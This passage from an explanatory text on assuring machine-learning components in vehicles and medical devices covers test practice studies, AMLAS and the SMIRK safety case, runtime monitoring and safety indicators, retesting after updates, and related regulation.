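Researchers can observe part of practice directly by reading test code. For *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023), Openja, Khomh and colleagues took the 500 most popular of almost 30,000 GitHub projects and kept the 11 that contained a trained model, had at least five test files and met several other conditions. These included the driving program Apollo, a voice assistant and a tool for drug discovery. They then read a random sample of each project's tests, for example, 207 of Apollo's 439.

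They sorted the tests by the property tested, such as correctness or efficiency, and by the stage of work. The table gives the share of tests at selected stages.

| Stage | Average over all properties | Tests of correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Preparing input features | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| Evaluating the model | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| Monitoring | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Deployment | 4.0% | 4.2% |
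| Whole system | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The average weights every property equally, however few tests it had, so the correctness column is easier to interpret. In both columns, tests of training were at least eight times as common as tests of the whole system.

A small share of system tests is not necessarily a fault, because one system test can exercise the entire product, while a test of a single function may take three lines. A common rule of thumb is to write fewer tests at higher levels. The monitoring row counts tests in the code, which developers can run before release, so it does not show that anyone monitored the product afterwards.

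The study is now mainly of historical interest, and its sample is also limited. Openja and colleagues required five test files, which excluded the projects with the least testing, so their sample can't show how many projects have hardly any tests. Popular public projects may also differ from the private software in cars and hospitals.

### Where stated and observed practice differ

The interviewees at driving companies described testing at every level up to the complete car, whereas the public code mostly tests the early stages of building a model. The two studies concern different organisations, and a GitHub project would not normally contain the results of a company's track tests, so this difference does not establish a gap between what developers say and what they do. Researchers would need interviews and test records from the same company to establish one. Song and colleagues did not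 watch any testing or inspect any records, so their results describe what people said about their work.

Those accounts may make the work sound more orderly than it is. An engineer asked how the company tests may describe the official process and leave out the times when a deadline cut it short. Some interviewees admitted to such limits, which makes their accounts more credible, but nine interviews are too few to show how often tests are cut short.

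Small samples are also weak evidence that something is rare. None of the nine interviewees reported an established method for deciding whether test scenarios cover enough situations. By the zero-failure bound, even a random sample of nine would be consistent with up to about 28% of driving companies having one. This sample was not random, and companies with links to university researchers may test more carefully than others or be more willing to discuss their problems.

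A single interview can still show that a problem exists. If one engineer has seen a model behave differently after it was converted to run on a car's computer, other manufacturers have a reason to test their own converted models, however common the problem is.

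## Safety cases that join test results with monitoring

A safety case for a car explains why its detector's test results, track runs and monitoring plan together show that the car is safe enough to sell. It starts with a claim about the whole car and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also states the assumptions behind each step.

### From a hazard to a signal in use

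One line of argument for the braking car might run as follows:

1. *Hazard.* The car hits a pedestrian because it did not brake in time.
2. *System requirement.* The car may have at most one dangerous miss in 10,000 encounters.
3. *Component requirement.* The detector may cause at most half of these, or one in 20,000 encounters.
4. *Evidence.* The detector handled 60,000 recorded encounters without a failure.
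5. *Assumption.* The recordings resemble the places and conditions in which people drive the car.
6. *Signal in use.* The manufacturer tracks how much of the driving takes place at night, in rain and in each type of street.

If owners begin to drive mostly at night, the test result remains true of the recordings but no longer supports the claim. The manufacturer would learn this only by monitoring whether the assumption about driving conditions still holds, not by repeating the test.

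### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known method for building such an argument around a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a car that has to recognise stop signs. At each stage of AMLAS, engineers produce evidence and fit it into a ready-made pattern of argument.

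1. *Scope.* Engineers decide how many missed stop signs are tolerable, for example by comparison with a careful human driver, and derive requirements for the detector. It must find a sign in 95% of pictures taken within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of pictures, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. *Model requirements.* They translate these into something a developer can measure. In the example, this is a score of at least 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. The model must reach it in specified amounts of rain, fog and glare, and with damaged or partly hidden signs.
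3. *Data.* They check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Photographs from Germany, for instance, contain signs that do not exist on British roads, so engineers remove those before training a model for Britain.
4. *Training.* Developers record their decisions and choose among the candidate models that meet the requirements, weighing missed signs against false ones.
5. *Verification.* People who did not develop the model test it on new data, including hard cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.
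6. *Deployment.* Engineers record their assumptions about the hardware and the conditions of use, test the installed model and plan how to monitor it. The car's computer in the example needs a compressed version of the model, so they rerun the verification tests on that version.

The second stage can weaken the argument because a model can score 0.90 with many missed signs and few false detections, or the reverse. Paterson and colleagues therefore require engineers to show that the chosen score guarantees all three original requirements.

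In the fifth stage, engineers deliberately include a larger share of hard cases in the verification data than occurs in use, so the error rate on those data does not estimate the error rate in use. To estimate that rate, they also need a representative sample, or they have to weight the results by operating conditions.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the system's safety requirements as given. Paterson and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with methods that cover the whole system. They also list as an open question how to monitor whether the requirements and the evidence remain valid throughout a product's life.

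### SMIRK's requirements and results

Borg and colleagues completed all six AMLAS stages for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, and published the 34 documents, datasets and other items that AMLAS calls for. They derived two requirements for the learned part from the top requirement, which is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The learned part must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, and it must reject objects that do not resemble the training data. They then added numerical limits.

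Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model ran the final component test on 208,884 new pictures. The pictures showed three people who had not appeared in the earlier data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with input monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
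| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the input monitor. The monitor solved that problem but made missed pedestrians almost 18 times as common. It could not have reduced misses, because it only checks pictures in which the detector has already reported a pedestrian.

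Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, but the last row makes this doubtful. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but they judge the results against a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The averages also hide a problem with one of the three people, the construction worker. The monitor caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them (92%) were of the worker. If each person appeared in about a third of the nearby pictures, the system missed the worker in roughly 9% of the worker's nearby pictures, which is above the 7% limit. The monitor probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar because the training data showed only three people, in casual or business clothes. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it continues to reject it, so a single wrong rejection could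 stop the car from braking for that person at all.

The system tests did not reveal this. Only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios included the construction worker. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25, though it still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and hardly slowed before the collision. In the other, braking reduced the speed from 40 to 11 km/h. Both tests counted as passes because the requirement was to brake, not to avoid a collision. None of the 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and other shapes caused ghost braking.

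SMIRK's safety case also includes a log of known weaknesses, such as distant children and people at the edge of the picture. With the monitor, the system missed about 22% of the people only partly in view. A manufacturer could use such a log to decide what to watch after release. SMIRK has never been on a road, so its safety case contains no field data. Borg and colleagues leave it to future work to update the case as the system evolves.

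### How data from use enter the argument

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two ways such data can change a safety case. *Online* monitoring compares the component's performance with its requirements while it is running, so that the system can switch to a backup. *Offline* monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. For example, when clinicians began to use a decision-support system for prostate cancer, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had missed. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The existing tests would have counted a correct diagnosis as a success, so the developers had to return to the hazard analysis.

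Operating without failures can also strengthen a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe an approach called bootstrapping. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, a test of 10,000 hours without a failure makes another 100,000 hours without one likely. That might be enough to cover the first year, when few copies are in use. If the first year passes without failures, that record supports a second year with more copies, and so on.

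Bootstrapping works only if the future resembles the past, and a software update can break that condition. It also needs the initial 95%, which has to come from understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present for learned components. By their argument, bootstrapping suits a simple conventional backup, such as braking on radar alone, much better than it suits the pedestrian detector.

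### Safety performance indicators and UL 4600

A *safety performance indicator* is a statistic about a product that engineers link to a claim in the safety case. They set a threshold for it beyond which the claim no longer holds. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for evaluating autonomous products, contains extensive requirements for these indicators.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car whose safety case claims that it will not hit pedestrians. A supporting claim is that the car stays at least one metre away from them. If it repeatedly passes people at half a metre, the supporting claim is false even though nobody has been hurt, and engineers have to repair the car, the argument or both. Dirty sensors may explain the problem in a single car, but if the whole fleet does it, the design or the safety case is probably at fault.

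A single event disproves a claim that something never happens, but testing a claim about a rate requires counting events. Suppose the manufacturer of the braking car claims at most one case of ghost braking per 100,000 kilometres. It should then expect up to ten cases in a million kilometres. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, chance alone would produce 16 or more cases about 5% of the time. Sixteen cases are therefore reasonable grounds for an alarm, but 11 are not.

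An indicator can only test claims that someone wrote down. Waymo could have tracked violations per stopped school bus from the start, but only if its safety case had included a claim about school buses.

### Combining test and runtime evidence in one number

In most safety cases, test results provide the quantitative evidence, and monitors are cited only as a further reason for confidence. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) proposes combining the two in one calculation. Its example is again a stop-sign detector, which is allowed to miss a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of pictures that contain one.

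Their method uses four quantities:

- t is an upper bound on the detector's miss rate, from testing.
- s is the share of use outside the intended conditions, for example when a car approved for Germany crosses into France.
- d is a lower bound on the share of misses that a runtime check catches.
- g is the share of out-of-scope use that the system recognises.

If the detector always fails outside its intended conditions, which is the most cautious assumption, then

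rate of misses without a warning ≤ t × (1 − s) × (1 − d) + s × (1 − g).

Kläs and colleagues use a slightly simpler approximation that gives the same results here. The table shows how each piece of evidence changes the miss rate the test may allow.

| Evidence included so far | Highest permissible value of t |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope | 0.15% |
| A runtime check catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
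| GPS reveals about half of the out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| Up to 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The 30% comes from a check that caught 85 of about 200 of the detector's own misses, or 42.5%, reduced to allow for chance.

Label errors greatly reduce the number of signs the detector can miss. With testing alone and 100,000 pictures, it has to miss fewer than 149 signs to meet the target with 99.99% confidence. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, it has to miss fewer than 64, because each wrong label could hide a miss.

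The least reliable number is the share of out-of-scope use, which engineers have to estimate partly from expert opinion. If it were 0.2% instead of 0.05%, and the system could not recognise any of it, out-of-scope use would take up the whole allowance and leave none for the detector's errors. Kläs and colleagues advise against lowering this estimate because a system includes a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, so engineers can measure such a detector's false alarms but not how much it misses. GPS is different because engineers can estimate how reliably it shows that a car has left Germany.

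Combining several bounds also reduces confidence in the result. The loss is negligible for two bounds that each hold with 99.99% confidence, since they hold together with at least 99.98% confidence. With three bounds at the usual 95%, the guaranteed confidence that all of them hold drops to 85%.

The calculation counts failures one picture at a time, although the harm depends on how the rest of the system responds to those failures. SYSAI is an attempt to analyse a component and its system together and pass the results to runtime monitors. The ten-second alarm rule in He and colleagues' self-steering aircraft shows why this is useful. Engineers could not have derived the rule from the neural network alone, because it depends on how the steering corrects errors.

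### A worked example for the braking car

The table links each claim about the braking car to a test, a signal and a response. All the numbers are illustrative. The acceptance thresholds use the sample-size calculations for tests before release.

| Claim | Test level | Accept at release if | Signal in use | Alarm if | Response | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector is wrong on at most 2% of pictures | Component | At most 175 errors in 10,000 labelled pictures | 390 random pictures, labelled every 20 days | 13 or more errors | Label more pictures to find the cause; restore the old version if an update is to blame | Repeat, with some new pictures |
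| The detector fails in at most 1 of 20,000 encounters | Component, on continuous recordings | No failure in 60,000 encounters | Radar tracks an object ahead, but the detector reports nobody for five pictures | The rate doubles | Label these recordings | Replay all the recordings |
| The braking software learns of a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds | Subsystem | No late report in 3,000 replayed encounters | Time stamps in each car | More than 0.1% of reports are late | Warn the driver and inspect the car | Replay on the car's own computer |
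| The car has at most 1 dangerous miss in 10,000 encounters | System | No dangerous miss in 30,000 closed-loop encounters | Collisions and near misses | One collision in which the car braked late or not at all | Stop further releases and investigate | Replay all, and rerun those in which braking changes |
| Ghost braking occurs at most once in 100,000 km | System | None in 300,000 km | Drivers press the accelerator during automatic braking | 16 cases in a million km | Review the recordings; restore the old version if necessary | Replay road recordings, and drive again where braking changes |
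| At most 10% of driving is in the dark | Assumption about use | 8% in a trial fleet | Picture brightness and use of headlights | 12% in any month | Recalculate the failure rates and test more at night | No repeat, unless the update changes where or when people can use the system |

The alarms differ in speed and in the strength of their evidence. Thirteen errors in 390 pictures are direct evidence that the component has become worse, but this evidence arrives slowly. A disagreement between radar and camera appears at once, but it may only mean that the radar has detected a metal sign. It therefore justifies labeling the recording but not withdrawing the car.

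The alarm for collisions is deliberately stricter than the claim. One collision does not disprove a rate of one dangerous miss in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet has 100,000 encounters a year, the claim allows ten dangerous misses, although drivers may prevent some of the collisions by braking. But a single collision can reveal a cause that the safety case had ruled out, and waiting for enough collisions to disprove the rate would be hard to defend.

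Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each travel 40 kilometres a day covers a million kilometres every two and a half days. If the true rate of ghost braking were exactly at the limit, the manufacturer would have about seven false alarms a year, so it would need a higher threshold or a method designed for continuous monitoring. The fleet would need labels for only about 18 batches of pictures a year, and checking them would cause about one false alarm.

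### What to test again after an update

AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update of the component. The safety case helps them decide what else to repeat, because it records which claims depend on evidence about the old model. In the table, replacing the detector does not affect the assumption about night driving, but it removes the direct support for every other claim. The input monitor also needs new tests.

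Repeating 30,000 closed-loop encounters for every update would be too expensive. Instead, engineers can save the camera and radar data from the original encounters and replay them through the new version. If the new version starts to brake at the same moment as the old one, and later pictures cannot cancel the braking, the rest of the encounter would be the same and the old result still applies. Engineers need to rerun only the encounters in which the new version brakes earlier, later or not at all.

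This argument holds only if the saved encounters still represent the operating conditions and the new version runs on the same hardware with the same brakes. If developers also use the recordings to choose between versions, the model will gradually become better at those encounters than at others. The manufacturer should therefore withhold some recordings from the developers and replace them regularly.

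### What the law requires

US law lets medical device makers agree on such retesting in advance. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, their likely benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan is optional, but a manufacturer without one may need a new application for each significant change.

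Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written monitoring plan. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this duty from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Article 72 does not apply directly to the braking car, because the Act leaves vehicles mainly to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.

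ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024, gives carmakers more specific guidance on AI safety in road vehicles. It covers safety arguments and measures during operation, and Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS supported its development. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard, and it is not law. The US braking standard is law but does not require a safety case.

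### Confirmation bias and the search for counterarguments

People who set out to show that a product is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias, and argues that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. The standard example is a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades.

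A safety case can include a search for objections to its own claims. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues ask engineers to write down *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might fail. Some defeaters suggest that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector misses a child. Others only weaken the support for it, such as a test that included no children. Engineers have to answer each defeater with evidence or change the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, a separate argument that the claim is wrong.

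SMIRK shows how this could help. Suppose a reviewer had written, "The monitor may reject people whose clothes do not appear in the training data." The published results were already enough to answer this, because they listed misses separately for men, women and children, and the only man in the final test was the construction worker. Borg and colleagues examined the results for children in detail because that group had the lowest accuracy, and found that they met the limits. They did not examine the results for the construction worker in the same way, though his additional misses came from the monitor.

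Defeaters do not fully remove the bias, because somebody still has to think of them and decide when an answer is good enough. Bloomfield and colleagues treat methods for calculating the remaining doubt as a research topic, and expect that in many cases engineers will simply judge that a defeater no longer matters. If those engineers also built the product, they may dismiss a doubt for the same reasons they would have overlooked it. It is therefore safer to give the counter-case, the raw test results and the data from use to people who gain nothing from the product's release.
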